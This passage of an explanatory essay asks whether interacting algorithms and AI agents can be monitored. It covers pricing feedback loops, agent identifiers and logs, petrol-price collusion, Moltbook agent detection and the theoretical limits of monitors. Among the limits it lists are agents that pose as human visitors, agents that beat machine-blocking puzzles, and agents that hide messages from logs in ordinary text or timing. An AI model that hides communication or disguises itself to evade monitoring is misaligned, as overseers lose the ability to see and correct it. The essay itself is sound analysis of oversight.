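# Can all interacting algorithms be monitored, and can their interactions be predicted in advance?

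## What does it mean to monitor interacting algorithms, and why is it doubted?

An algorithm is a procedure that a computer carries out automatically, from a two-line rule for setting a price to a large AI model. Algorithms interact when the output of one changes what another does, directly or through something they share, such as a price. Those with different owners interact in online shops, on stock exchanges, on roads and in computer networks. Some of these interactions cause harm that no single algorithm would cause alone. Monitoring means observing algorithms while they run, to detect such harm and act on it. In *The Problem of Algorithmic Collisions*, Maurice Chiodo and Dennis Müller (2025) doubt that anyone can do this completely, or always in time.

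### Two booksellers on Amazon

In the spring of 2011, two sellers on Amazon offered new copies of Peter Lawrence's *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print developmental biology book from 1992. Used copies started at $35.54. The new ones cost $1,730,045.91 and $2,198,177.95, according to Nanopolitan's *Internet Meme of the Day* (2011). In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen describes reloading the page repeatedly and working out both sellers' rules from the prices alone. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook raised its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

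Each rule made commercial sense. Profnath presumably had a copy and wanted its price to be slightly below the others. Eisen guessed that bordeebook had no copy and relied on its excellent ratings to attract a buyer, after which it would have bought profnath's copy and kept the difference in price.

One full round multiplies both prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, a rise of 26.8%. Starting from the two recorded prices, the rules give this:

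| Round | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1,730,046 | $2,198,178 |
| 1 | $2,194,441 | $2,788,233 |
| 2 | $2,783,493 | $3,536,675 |
| 3 | $3,530,663 | $4,486,021 |
| 10 | about $18.65 million | about $23.70 million |

Eisen's record agrees with the calculation to within a dollar at round 2, where he noted $3,536,675.57, and the peak of $23,698,655.93 on 18 April falls on round 10. (Chiodo and Müller print profnath's factor as 0.9963, which gives growth of 26.6%. That is a slip. Eisen saw the two prices within $5,000 of each other at nearly $2.8 million, and a factor of 0.9963 would have left a gap of about $10,000. Chiodo (2026), in *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics*, has the right figure.)

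On 19 April profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's followed to $134.97, still 1.270589 times as much. The climb ended because one seller had noticed it. Nobody recorded the price at which it began. If it began near the prices of 19 April, it had been running for about six weeks before anyone in Eisen's laboratory looked for the book.

The two rules formed a feedback loop, a cycle in which each algorithm's output becomes the other's input, so that a change can grow. Prices climb without limit if the product of the two factors is above 1, and sink if it is below 1. Since profnath undercut bordeebook by only 0.17% each round, almost any markup by bordeebook would have pushed the price up. Against a competitor with a fixed price, either rule would have immediately set a reasonable price and kept it. The fault lay in the algorithmic environment, which is all the algorithms that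 can affect one another in a given setting, plus whatever they share.

Several parties could each see part of the interaction. The sellers were the deployers, meaning that they used the algorithms but may not have built them. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes a Financial Times report on Amazon sellers who set such rules in third-party software. Each seller could look up its own rule, but Chiodo remarks that neither considered that the other algorithm might exist. Amazon was the platform operator, the party that runs the place where algorithms interact, and it displayed both prices. Eisen was an outsider who could see those prices in a web browser.

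Neither pricing rule was an AI agent, which is an AI system that uses tools to pursue a task over many steps with little human direction. The behavior of an agent that books flights or negotiates a contract can't be reduced to one multiplication, and nobody could work out its rule from a web page in a few days.

### What Chiodo and Müller claim

Chiodo and Müller released the first version of their paper on 26 May 2025 as an "early concept paper" and noted that they planned to add to it. They say they wrote it in some haste, before they fully understood the problem or its remedies. Chiodo cites a second version in his course notes of October 2026. The summary of the first version contains three claims in one sentence.

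The opening claim is that, arguably, "it will never be possible to see everything". At best, deployers know what their own algorithms do, and platform operators know how algorithms interact on their own platforms. Nobody has both kinds of knowledge for all interacting algorithms.

Predicting how algorithms will affect one another would be hard even for an observer who could see everything, because algorithms that are safe in isolation can be dangerous together. Chiodo and Müller imagine two self-driving cars from different manufacturers approaching each other head-on. To avoid a crash, one veers left and the other veers right, so they collide anyway. Each manufacturer may have tested its car carefully, but mostly on data from roads full of human drivers.

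The remaining claim is about response time, the time between the start of a harmful interaction and an action that stops it. Feedback between computers can happen too fast for the people watching it to respond, as in the Flash Crash of 2010, when American share prices plunged and recovered within 36 minutes.

The three claims differ in strength. Only the claim about sight contains the word "never", and "arguably" softens it. Chiodo and Müller call forecasting and response only "a significant challenge". Chiodo is milder still in his later course notes, where he writes that the designers of each algorithm may at first be unable to detect a collision. He also asks developers to build in ways to detect, dampen and ultimately prevent such events, which would be pointless if detection and prevention never worked.

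### Three strengths of "impossible"

The answer depends largely on the kind of limit involved. Some things are mathematically or physically impossible. Chiodo's course notes give the example that no program can determine, for every piece of code, whether that code computes the function f(n) = n + 1, and no budget or law can change this. But particular cases may still be decidable, and we can predict where two multiplication rules will lead without a general method.

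Monitoring can also be possible but take more effort or money than anyone will spend. Chiodo and Müller call a register of all algorithms totally infeasible because most algorithms are very small and companies would refuse to reveal trade secrets. These are obstacles of effort and incentive, which change when technology gets cheaper or a legislature decides that disclosure is worth requiring.

The claim that interacting algorithms cannot be monitored, in its weakest sense, means that people do not monitor them today. Chiodo and Müller compare the present situation to the Wild West, by which they mean that no comprehensive list of deployed algorithms exists and few standards require anyone to flag the use of AI. A new rule could change that within a few years.

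Most of the support in their paper for "never" is of the second and third sort, cost and present practice, and the paper does not prove that complete observation is impossible. The book case is weaker support than its fame suggests, because both prices were public, the forecast took one multiplication, and every round left a day in which to act. A crude price ceiling in either seller's software would have stopped the climb, and Eisen noted that neither had one. The episode is good evidence that sensible rules can together produce absurd results, and that even an easy case can go unwatched for weeks. Showing that seeing, forecasting or reacting is impossible in a stronger sense would require other evidence.

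### Why each claim needs its own evidence

Failures to see, forecast and react have different causes, and each can occur without the others. Chiodo and Müller give an example of each, though not to make this point.

Sight can fail alone. Generative AI systems, which produce text and images, learn partly from web pages that other such systems wrote. When developers repeat this over many generations, the output grows narrower and less coherent, an effect that researchers call model collapse. No company can reliably pick out what all the other companies' systems have added to the web. The loop is slow, however, and since researchers described it in 2024 its direction has been predictable. (Before then nobody had forecast it either, and Chiodo and Müller think that much of the damage dates from that time.)

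An interaction that nobody predicted can still be observed and stopped. One of the two authors once sat at a dinner where the host kept refilling a guest's plate and the guest kept emptying it. In the host's culture an empty plate shames the host, while in the guest's culture leftovers insult the cook. Nobody had expected this to happen, but everybody at the table could see every step, and the author had ample time to stop it by explaining each person's custom to the other.

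People monitoring algorithms can react too late even when they know exactly what will happen. Suppose the two booksellers had repriced ten times a second instead of once a day, which any computer could manage. Even if they had published both rules in advance and someone had worked out the outcome to the cent, the price of a $20 book would have passed $2 million within five seconds.

Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reframing AI Loss of Control* that staying in control of something requires a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention, and that a breakdown in any of the three can lead to a loss of control. The three claims fit this framework closely. On this view the doubts add up, because better sensing is of little use to someone who cannot act in time.

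However, the three abilities can partly substitute for one another. An electrical safety switch in a house, which Chiodo and Müller themselves mention, cuts the power when a fault occurs, even though nobody predicted the fault. A seller who foresees a price spiral can set a maximum price in the software and then doesn't need to watch the page. A proof that one of the three abilities is impossible would therefore not show that protection is impossible.

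### A wider list of multi-agent risks

Hammond, Chan and many colleagues raised this concern before Chiodo and Müller did, earlier in 2025, in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, a taxonomy published through the Cooperative AI Foundation. It deals mainly with advanced AI agents, which Chiodo and Müller regard as a special case of their own subject.

Hammond and colleagues sort failures by what the agents are after. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to act together. In conflict, agents with different goals end up with an outcome that could have been better for at least one of them at no cost to the rest. Collusion is cooperation where people wanted competition, as in a market. Beneath these failures lie seven risk factors, and three of them bear directly on monitoring:

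- information asymmetries, where private information leads to miscoordination, deception or conflict;
- network effects, where a small change in some agents, or in who is connected to whom, dramatically changes the behaviour of the whole group;
- destabilising dynamics, where systems that adapt to one another produce feedback loops and unpredictable behaviour.

Private information makes interactions hard to observe, network effects make them hard to forecast, and feedback makes them hard both to forecast and to react to in time. The other four factors are selection pressures that favour undesirable agents, difficulties with commitment and trust, emergent agency (harmless parts that combine into something with new goals or abilities), and new security threats.

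The book case fits this scheme only in part. It is a clear example of a feedback loop, but "conflict" is an awkward word for the outcome, because a rule that multiplies by 1.270589 has no goals.

Hammond and colleagues also ran an experiment close to the imagined head-on encounter. They trained one copy of the language model GPT-3.5 on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an emergency vehicle, and another on Indian rules, under which they pull over to the left. Another model described traffic scenes to both. The models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 without the special training. Because the experimenters built in the clash, the result doesn't measure how often real vehicles' rules would conflict, and a person who knew both rulebooks could have predicted it. But it does show that each model's competence at its own country's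 rules did not prevent the failures.

Hammond and colleagues do not treat these obstacles as final in their taxonomy. They list better simulations, monitoring of networks and ways to stabilise feedback as research to pursue.

### Collision and collusion

Chiodo and Müller use "algorithmic collision" to mean an unforeseen and harmful interaction between algorithms that may be safe in isolation. They warn against confusing it with "algorithmic collusion", by which they mean algorithms intentionally working together to get round rules or restrictions.

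*Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) attributes the intention to the designers. It argues that pricing algorithms sustain prices above the competitive level only if somebody has tuned their parameters jointly for that purpose, which would make it explicit collusion by people. The paper acknowledges that this is a minority position. If pricing algorithms can instead learn to keep prices high without any such arrangement, high prices could be unforeseen by every deployer and still profitable for all of them, and the distinction between the two words would be less clear.

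The price of the book about flies rose to $23 million, several hundred thousand times that of a used copy. This looks like extreme price-fixing, but there was no sign of an agreement, and neither seller stood to profit because nobody was going to pay that much.

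## How many interactions are there, and how much of them can anyone see today?

The two booksellers on Amazon made one pair. A third seller with pricing software would have made three pairs, and a fourth would have made six. In general, N algorithms can form N(N − 1)/2 pairs, because each can meet N − 1 others and multiplying N by N − 1 counts every pair twice. So 1,200 AI agents can form 719,400 pairs, and 30,000 agents, roughly the number that Anthropic reported running at one time in 2026, can form 449,985,000.

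Some interactions need more than two participants. If seller A sets its price from B's, B from C's and C from A's, the three form a feedback loop, though no two of them do. N algorithms can form 2^N possible groups, because each algorithm is either in or out of a group. Subtracting the empty group and the N groups of one leaves 2^N − N − 1 groups of two or more.

These formulas count possible interactions, but most algorithms never interact. If each of the N algorithms interacts with k others on average, there are only Nk/2 links. The table shows the difference when k is 6.

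| Algorithms | Possible pairs | Links at 6 contacts each | Possible groups of two or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 30 | 1,013 |
| 1,200 | 719,400 | 3,600 | a number with 362 digits |
| 30,000 | 449,985,000 | 90,000 | a number with 9,031 digits |

With 1,200 agents, there are too many possible groups for any computer to test one at a time in advance. Recording what happens is a much smaller job, because it takes one record for each algorithm or link.

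### Few links, but unknown ones

The figure of six contacts comes from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents only that opened in January 2026. For *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) collected two weeks of posts and a sample of the comments, and linked two agents if one had commented on the other's post. This gave a network of 22,620 agents and 67,836 linked pairs, or about one in every 3,800 possible pairs. Li had complete threads for only 11.6% of the comments, so the real network was denser. Even if the missing comments added new links at the same rate, fewer than one pair in 400 would have been in contact.

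A disturbance can still travel far through a thin network. *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (2026) found that short chains of contacts connected agents across the whole site. The links were also hard to predict. In Li's data, 85.9% of first contacts began when an agent replied to a little-noticed new post by a stranger, so a list of one day's contacts would have been a poor guide to the next day's. Comments also don't capture every interaction, because an agent can read a post and change its behaviour elsewhere without leaving a comment.

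Algorithms that affect one another through a single price can be easier to monitor, because each needs only one connection to that price. If 30,000 trading programs use one exchange, all 30,000 connections run through the exchange's computers, and the exchange can record every order without knowing which of the 450 million pairs matter. The number of pairs is therefore a weaker argument against monitoring than it looks. Links that run through the systems of many owners are harder to monitor, because each owner keeps a separate record or none.

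### Who sees which part

Suppose a traveller asks an AI agent to book a flight and a hotel. The company that runs the agent can see the request, the agent's steps and every reply the agent receives. The airline can see what the agent did on the airline's website, but it normally can't see the hotel booking, the traveller's instructions or the reasons for an abandoned purchase. If the airline's pricing software raises the fare in response to the agent's repeated searches, the company that runs the agent can see the higher fare but not the rule behind it.

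| Party | What it can see | What it usually misses |
|---|---|---|
| Company running an agent for its users | The agent's inputs and outputs | The workings of the other side's algorithm |
| Platform operator or tool provider | Requests and transactions on its own service | The agent's goal and its activity elsewhere |
| Cloud company renting out the computers | How much computing a customer uses | What the computing is for, unless it inspects the customer's data |
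| Regulator | What companies report or hand over | Everything else that is not public |

The top row often involves several companies. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) gives the example of Duolingo, whose language-learning app used OpenAI's GPT-4. Duolingo received its users' data, and OpenAI had to process the same data to produce the answers. Both companies' customers expected privacy, which limits what the model's host can do with the data it processes.

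HubSpot, which makes business software, lets companies assemble agents from templates. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that HubSpot can't anticipate every setting in which its customers will use these agents, and that the customers can't inspect the underlying model. So the customer, which is the deployer, doesn't fully know what its own algorithm does. Chiodo and Müller's best case assumes that deployers at least know their own systems, which is optimistic here.

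### Identifiers, monitoring and logs

*Visibility into AI Agents* (Chan, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) describes three ways to make agents' activity more visible. Agent identifiers show the other party in an interaction that an AI agent is involved, and possibly which one. Real-time monitoring checks an agent's activity as it happens, and activity logs record it for later.

The simplest identifier is the user-agent string, a line of text that a program sends with each request to a website to state what software it is. Web browsers have long sent one. Anyone can copy the text, so careful website operators also check whether the request comes from an internet address that the agent's developer has published. A digital signature is stronger. The developer signs each request with a secret key, and the website checks the signature against a public key. An impostor can't produce a valid signature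 without the secret key.

An identifier can also point to what Chan and colleagues call an agent card, which lists details such as the underlying model, its test results, the tools the agent may use and the person responsible for the agent. A bank could use the card to refuse a payment request from an agent that lacks a security certificate. A regulator who receives complaints about a scam could use it to find the company able to shut down the agent involved.

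Staufer and colleagues provide the most recent broad survey of how AI agents identify themselves. They examined 30 widely used agents as of 31 December 2025. Seven had published stable user-agent strings and IP address ranges. Six looked like human visitors because they used strings resembling Chrome's and ordinary residential or local addresses. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests, although the technology for signing already existed. For 21 of the 30, they found no documented practice of telling users or third parties by default that they were dealing with an AI. Some developers may have changed their practice during 2026.

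Real-time monitoring works best for clear rules, such as a spending limit or a ban on certain tools, because the monitor must decide at once. It doesn't need to store anything, and Chan and colleagues compare it to a filter that deletes an abusive message without keeping a copy of the chat. To monitor interactions, it has to combine information about several agents. Thousands of agents moving money quickly at the same time may overwhelm a bank, even though one agent doing so may be harmless. Similarly, somebody has to compare sellers to notice signs of collusion, such as prices that rise and fall together.

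Someone who can combine the logs from both sides of an interaction can reconstruct it afterwards. Software for building agents often records their actions. Of the 30 agents in the index, ten gave users detailed traces of actions and reasoning, and six showed summaries. Twelve offered no usage monitoring, or only a notice when the user reached a limit. These figures cover what users and customers could see, not what developers recorded internally. Staufer and colleagues used public information and correspondence and did not inspect company systems.

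Some customers pay to avoid logs. Chan and colleagues reported in 2024 that cloud companies offered business customers language models without long-term logging of inputs and outputs, and used automatic checks for abuse instead. Google's version still kept records for 72 hours. Not keeping long-term logs protects trade secrets, but it also removes the evidence an investigator would need if a harmful interaction came to light a month later.

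### What the surveys and registers cover

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) has the largest count of tools for AI agents. It covers tools offered through the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting an agent to other software. A small program called a server offers the agent one or more tools, for example to read a calendar or send an email. Stein searched for servers on GitHub, where programmers publish code, and Smithery, a directory of such servers. Of 73,338 candidates, 19,388 were verified as servers, and these offered 177,436 tools.

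Tools that take actions, such as editing a file or sending money, rose from 27% of downloads in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. The number of public servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Regulators can use these figures to see where trouble might appear, and Stein's project included a trial with British financial authorities for that purpose.

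However, the method tracks tools rather than interactions. Stein could match only 3,854 servers, a fifth of the total, to download figures. A download shows that someone installed a server, but not whether or how often an agent used it. The data also exclude companies' private tools, so Stein treats the results as a lower bound. Half of downloads are now for general-purpose tools such as browser control, and knowing that an agent has a browser doesn't reveal which sites it visits or what it does there.

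The AI Agent Index covers far fewer systems in more depth. Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates and kept 30, leaving out products that companies use only internally and agents built for one narrow job. They looked for 45 facts about each system and found no information for 227 of the 1,350 entries, including 135 of the 240 on safety. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies replied with substantive comments. Even for the best-known products, much of the basic information remained unavailable to outside researchers.

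Public registers of algorithms cover the government's own systems. In *Focus on AI in Central Government* (2024), the Netherlands Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems at 70 public bodies that answered its questions. Only 5% of the systems were in the public Dutch register. In Britain, the House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in *Use of AI in Government* (2025) that the national register held only 33 records in January 2025. Both governments have been adding entries since then, but disclosure should be easiest in the public sector, because a government can order its own departments to report. Neither register was designed to list private pricing software or trading algorithms, or to show which systems affect one another.

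Finance has far more supervision, but its authorities also say their view is incomplete. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, wrote in *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) that monitoring of AI adoption was still at an early stage, held back by data gaps and a lack of common definitions. A supervisor may have a record of every trade on an exchange without knowing which trades came from an AI model or how many banks bought the same model.

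### Inferring the software from petrol prices

In the German petrol market, too, outsiders can see the prices but not the algorithms. The law requires stations to report every price change to a government unit, which passes the prices on to consumer apps within minutes. Economists therefore have a nearly complete record of what the stations charged, but it doesn't show whether a person or a program chose each price.

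Pricing software had become widely available in Germany by 2017, but there was no list of its buyers. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (2020), Stephanie Assad, Robert Clark, Daniel Ershov and Lei Xu inferred which petrol stations used it from how they set prices. They looked for sudden, lasting shifts in how often a station changed its price in a day, how large those changes were, and how quickly it responded to a nearby competitor. They classified a station as having adopted the software when at least two of these shifts happened at around the same time.

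They then compared margins, meaning the difference between the retail price and the wholesale cost. After adoption, margins rose by about 9% at stations with competitors nearby, with no such rise at stations without local competition. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. That increase appeared only about a year later, which would fit programs slowly learning not to undercut each other.

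A station might buy software because its market is already changing, so a before-and-after comparison could mislead. The economists therefore used adoption across the rest of a station's brand to predict its own, reasoning that head office makes such decisions for the whole chain. This deals with only part of the problem, because stations may still be misclassified. A new manager or pricing policy could also change a station's habits, and nobody outside the companies could check the classification.

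Still, the study found an effect that neither station's owner could have identified from their own accounts. Each would have seen higher profits after buying the software, but could not have known that the increase depended on the competitor buying it too. Outsiders could find the pattern because a law had made the prices public, though they found it years later and without seeing any of the algorithms.

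### Telling agents from people on Moltbook

On Moltbook, it was hard to tell whether an algorithm was acting at all. In the site's first days, some agents appeared to found a religion, discuss their own consciousness and publish manifestos against humanity. The posts were public and precisely timestamped, but researchers have not established how much of this the agents did on their own.

Even the number of participants was unclear. By 2 February 2026 the site displayed about 1.6 million registered agents, but *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only 20,894 that had posted anything. The best available count of the agents' owners came from the operator's security failure. Li recounts that the security company Wiz found the site's database unprotected and learned from it that about 17,000 human accounts were behind 1.5 million agents. The same weakness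 let people post directly under an agent's name.

Li tried to separate agents from people by the timing of their posts. Most Moltbook agents ran on OpenClaw, a program that wakes an agent at regular intervals, which on Moltbook default to four hours or more. For each author, Li divided the standard deviation of the intervals between posts by their average. An agent that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. One that waits one hour three times and then thirteen hours has the same average interval but scores above 1. Li called authors below 0.5 autonomous and those above 1 human-influenced.

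Of 9,838 authors with at least five posts, 15.3% counted as autonomous and 54.8% as human-influenced, with the rest in between. Another 46,094 authors, or 82% of the total, had posted too little to classify.

Irregular timing does not reliably indicate human control, because an agent may decide not to post when it wakes. If it posts at random with probability p at each waking, its score will settle near √(1 − p). An agent that nobody touches and that posts at half its wakings will score about 0.71, which puts it in the undecided group. It would have to post at more than three-quarters of its wakings to count as autonomous. An owner who switches off the computer at night adds more irregularity. Regular timing is stronger evidence of autonomy because, as Li notes, a person would need sustained effort to keep up four-hour intervals over dozens of posts. Li's 15.3% is therefore better evidence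 than the 54.8%. The evidence can be stronger still for single accounts. *Autoreflection* (Lewis, 2026) describes three Moltbook agents whose machine signatures rule out a person controlling them.

Li had no list of accounts known to be run by people or by agents against which to check the method, and relied instead on an accident. The site went offline after the security breach, and when it returned, every agent needed a new login. In the first six hours, 87.7% of the authors who posted had irregular timing, which Li takes as evidence that people had returned first. But elsewhere in the same paper Li writes that regular agents needed no manual setup and came back before the human operators did. Both can't be right. (Li also gives the length of the shutdown as 44 hours, though the start and end times in the paper are about 68 hours apart.)

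Luo and colleagues found that agents that resembled their owners more closely were also more likely to reveal private information about them. They tested whether this would still hold if people controlled some of the accounts, and it did. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) does not settle which accounts are human and acknowledges that its data may include some. The line between human and agent posts is also blurred. According to *When Agents Talk* (2026), owners write the files that shape an agent's opinions and manner, some in great detail and others loosely. A machine can therefore post on a regular schedule and still express exactly what its owner wanted.

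Timing was more useful for finding coordination. Four accounts had written 131,399 comments, nearly all on one day. That was almost a third of the comments Li had collected at that stage. Where several of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Independent agents would be very unlikely to do this hundreds of times by chance. Li was less sure who was responsible, because the timing suggested a single operator but the comments were so varied that there may have been several.

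### Which obstacles could law or money remove?

Commercial secrecy is the obstacle that the law could most easily reduce. The information usually exists, since companies need it to run and bill for their services. Stein and colleagues point to Britain's Digital Economy Act 2017, which lets the national statistics office require data from businesses, as a model for AI. A company can report figures in confidence, so that competitors don't see them. But Stein and colleagues also note that full confidentiality in other industries has led to conflicts between commercial interests and public safety.

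Privacy is different because much of it is intentional. An agent with access to a person's files and messages produces a log that is largely about that person. Luo and colleagues found that 34.6% of the Moltbook agents they studied had revealed sensitive information about their owners in public posts, including health and financial details. A full private log would contain far more such information. Funding can improve ways to remove names or release only totals, and a law can limit who sees the rest. These measures reduce the conflict between privacy and monitoring but don't end it, and a society may reasonably choose to leave some interactions unmonitored.

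National borders limit both solutions. Of the 30 agents in the index, 21 came from companies incorporated in the United States and five from companies in China. A regulator elsewhere can set conditions for access to its own market, but has little power over an interaction between two foreign systems that affects its country by changing a world price. Keeping information separate also gives an uneven picture of where agents are used. Stein's location data came from a download service with mainly Western users, so it probably understates the use of agents in China. Governments could agree to share records, and one government could not get the same result by spending more on technology.

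Developers who are willing to identify their agents can do so easily. The signing method already works, and Chan and colleagues suggest that banks and websites could give developers a reason to adopt identifiers by refusing requests without one. Unwilling developers are harder to deal with, because their agents can operate ordinary web pages as a person would. Puzzles meant to keep out machines no longer help much, since Lewis reports that agents have defeated every kind tested in recent evaluations. In early 2026, Wikipedia's editors identified an agent called Tom by asking on its discussion page whether there was a human behind it, and blocked it from editing. Questioning visitors individually works for an encyclopedia with suspicious volunteers, but an online shop with millions of customers would need proof of identity instead, which brings back the problem of privacy.

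Once a developer has released a model for download, anyone with suitable hardware can use it to run an agent privately, and no company sees its inputs and outputs. Large operations usually rent computers, so a law could require cloud companies to ask what such customers are running. That law would miss a few agents on a home computer. But those agents have to send something out to affect anyone else's algorithm, and if they use a shop, a bank or an exchange, its operator will have a record of their requests. When two privately run agents deal with each other directly, no outsider has a record.

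## Is complete observation impossible in principle?

Results from several fields bear on Chiodo and Müller's claim that it will never be possible to see everything. A proof that an observer can't know something usually describes two different situations that would leave the observer with the same record. Such a proof also shows how to overcome the limit, which is to give the observer any extra information that distinguishes the two situations.

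### Why separate computers have no common present

A complete view of interacting algorithms would presumably include what all of them are doing at a given moment. If they run on different computers, no observer can see this directly, because information from each computer takes time to arrive and the computers' clocks disagree slightly. *Time, Clocks, and the Ordering of Events in a Distributed System* (Lamport, 1978) shows what an observer can still know about the order of events.

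One event happened before another if both took place on the same computer in that order, or if the first was sending a message and the second was receiving it. These links form chains, so if *a* happened before *b* and *b* before *c*, then *a* happened before *c*. Lamport calls two events concurrent when no chain connects them. Neither can have affected the other, and the messages alone don't determine which came first.

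Real clocks can help establish the order of events, within limits. Lamport proved that computers which regularly exchange timestamps can keep their clocks within about d(2κτ + ξ) of one another. Here d is the largest number of links between any two computers, κ is the clocks' error rate, τ is the longest gap between messages on a link, and ξ is the unpredictable part of the delay. With three links, an error of one part in a million, a message every ten seconds and one millisecond of unpredictable delay, the clocks agree to within about 3.1 milliseconds. That is close enough for a cause in New York to get an earlier timestamp than its effect in London, since even light takes over 18 milliseconds to make the trip. But the error is far too large to order events between two trading programs in the same building that exchange messages in microseconds.

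Monitoring can also miss causes that lie outside the monitored system. In Lamport's example, a person enters a request on one computer and then phones a friend in another city, who enters a second request on a different computer. The system may give the second request the earlier timestamp because it has no record of the phone call. No procedure that relies only on events inside the system can guarantee the right order. Interacting algorithms can likewise be influenced by something outside the monitored platform, such as a price that an agent read on another website, so even a complete log of the platform may not contain the cause of what happened there.

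### A consistent snapshot of two accounts

Suppose account A at one bank holds $100 and account B at another holds $50. A sends $30 to B. An inspector who reads A before the money leaves and B after it arrives will count $100 + $80 = $180. An inspector who reads A after the money leaves and B before it arrives will count $70 + $50 = $120. Both totals are wrong, although every reading was accurate when it was taken.

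Chandy and Lamport, in *Distributed Snapshots* (1985), solved this problem without a common clock. One computer starts by recording its own state, then sends a special message, called a marker, along each outgoing connection before sending anything else. When another computer receives its first marker, it records its own state, records the connection that delivered the marker as empty, and sends out markers of its own. On each of its other incoming connections, it records the messages that arrive after it has recorded its state and before that connection's marker arrives.

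In the table, A starts the snapshot just before sending its $30, and B also sends $20 to A while the $30 is in transit.

| Event | A holds | B holds | Moving from A to B | Moving from B to A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A records $100 and sends a marker | $100 | $50 | 0 | 0 |
| A sends $30 | $70 | $50 | $30 | 0 |
| B sends $20 | $70 | $30 | $30 | $20 |
| A receives the $20 | $90 | $30 | $30 | 0 |
| B receives the marker, records $30 and sends a marker | $90 | $30 | $30 | 0 |
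| B receives the $30 | $90 | $60 | 0 | 0 |
| A receives B's marker | $90 | $60 | 0 | 0 |
| **The finished snapshot** | **$100** | **$30** | **0** | **$20** |

The snapshot adds up to the correct $150. A listed the $20 as money in transit because it arrived after A had recorded its balance but before B's marker. The $30 appears only as part of A's original $100.

The snapshot matches none of the rows above it, so the accounts were never in that state. But the two payments were concurrent, and if B had sent its money first, the accounts would have passed through the state in the snapshot. Chandy and Lamport proved that, in general, the system could have reached the recorded state from its state at the start of the recording, and could have gone on from there to its state at the end.

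A snapshot is good enough for detecting conditions that persist once they arise. In a deadlock, for example, each program waits for another and none can continue. If the snapshot contains a deadlock, the deadlock still exists when the recording ends. If it contains none, there was none when the recording began, though one may have formed since. Snapshots are less reliable for detecting a brief price spike, because they can miss one that happened or include one that didn't.

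The method doesn't require many messages. Kshemkalyani and Singhal's *Global State and Snapshot Recording Algorithms* (2008) explains that the recording is finished once every computer has received a marker on each incoming connection. A network of 30,000 agents with 90,000 links needs 180,000 markers, one in each direction on each link, plus messages to collect the results. All Things Distributed's *Back-to-Basics Weekend Reading* (2015) lists debugging and monitoring among the established uses of these techniques.

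However, the proof assumes that the set of participants is fixed and finite, that the connections deliver every message in order, and that everyone follows the procedure. A company can arrange this in its own data centre. On the open internet, competing companies' agents come and go, and their owners may refuse to report their states. Chandy and Lamport's method is not guaranteed to work there, but that doesn't prove that every other method would fail.

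A platform that handles everything on one central computer doesn't need markers, because it can log each request as it arrives. But requests may not arrive in the order they were sent. In another of Lamport's examples, a program sends a request to the central computer and then a message to a second program. The second program then sends its own request, which arrives before the first program's.

### What a single record can settle

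Even with a perfect log, an observer can't answer every question about the algorithms recorded in it. A log can show that the rule "no payment above $1,000" was broken, because it would contain the payment, and nothing that happens later can undo the violation. Computer scientists call such a rule a safety property. "The refund will eventually arrive" is a liveness property, which requires something good to happen at some point. The refund's arrival would confirm it, but no amount of waiting can refute it, since the money may still come later. In a system that never stops running, no finite log can confirm or refute "every request will eventually get an answer".

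Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) examines monitors that follow a running program and stop it when it is about to break a rule. Such a monitor can enforce a rule only under three conditions. Whether a run breaks the rule must depend on that run alone. Once a partial run has broken the rule, no continuation may make it acceptable again. Every violation must also be recognisable after a finite number of steps. Only safety properties meet all three conditions, and Schneider adds that such monitors can't enforce every safety property.

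This restriction is often manageable, because setting a deadline turns a liveness property into a safety property. A monitor that can't enforce "nobody will wait forever" can still enforce "nobody will wait more than 60 seconds", since a wait of 61 seconds is a definite violation.

A deadline doesn't help with questions that compare what happened with what would have happened in other circumstances. *Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) describes a program that may output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Suppose the secret and the output are both 1. The program may always reveal the secret, or it may ignore the secret and have output 1 by chance. To tell which, an observer must know what the program would have done if the secret had been 0. Similarly, one day's prices can't show whether a seller's software uses a competitor's confidential costs. Clarkson and Schneider call a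 property that depends on the whole set of possible runs a hyperproperty. Their other example is a limit on the average response time over all runs, where one slow run may be acceptable if the others are fast enough.

An observer can learn more by repeating the run. If the secret changes at random each time, a program that flips a fair coin has a 1 in 1,024 chance of matching it ten times in a row. Ten matches are therefore strong evidence, though not proof, that the output depends on the secret, but live markets rarely offer ten comparable runs. An observer can also analyse the program instead of its record. *Temporal Logics for Hyperproperties* (Clarkson, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2014) presents two formal languages for stating such properties and a method for checking them against a model of the system. The check requires an accurate model, which a seller may consider a trade secret.

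A monitor can also enforce a stricter rule than necessary. For example, it can stop a program from leaking a file by blocking every message the program sends after reading it. Schneider points out that monitors said to prevent information leaks actually do something like this, so they also block harmless messages.

Agents can also hide messages to each other in ordinary-looking text or in the timing of their actions, so a complete log of their exchanges may not reveal the hidden communication.

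### Working out what nobody has measured

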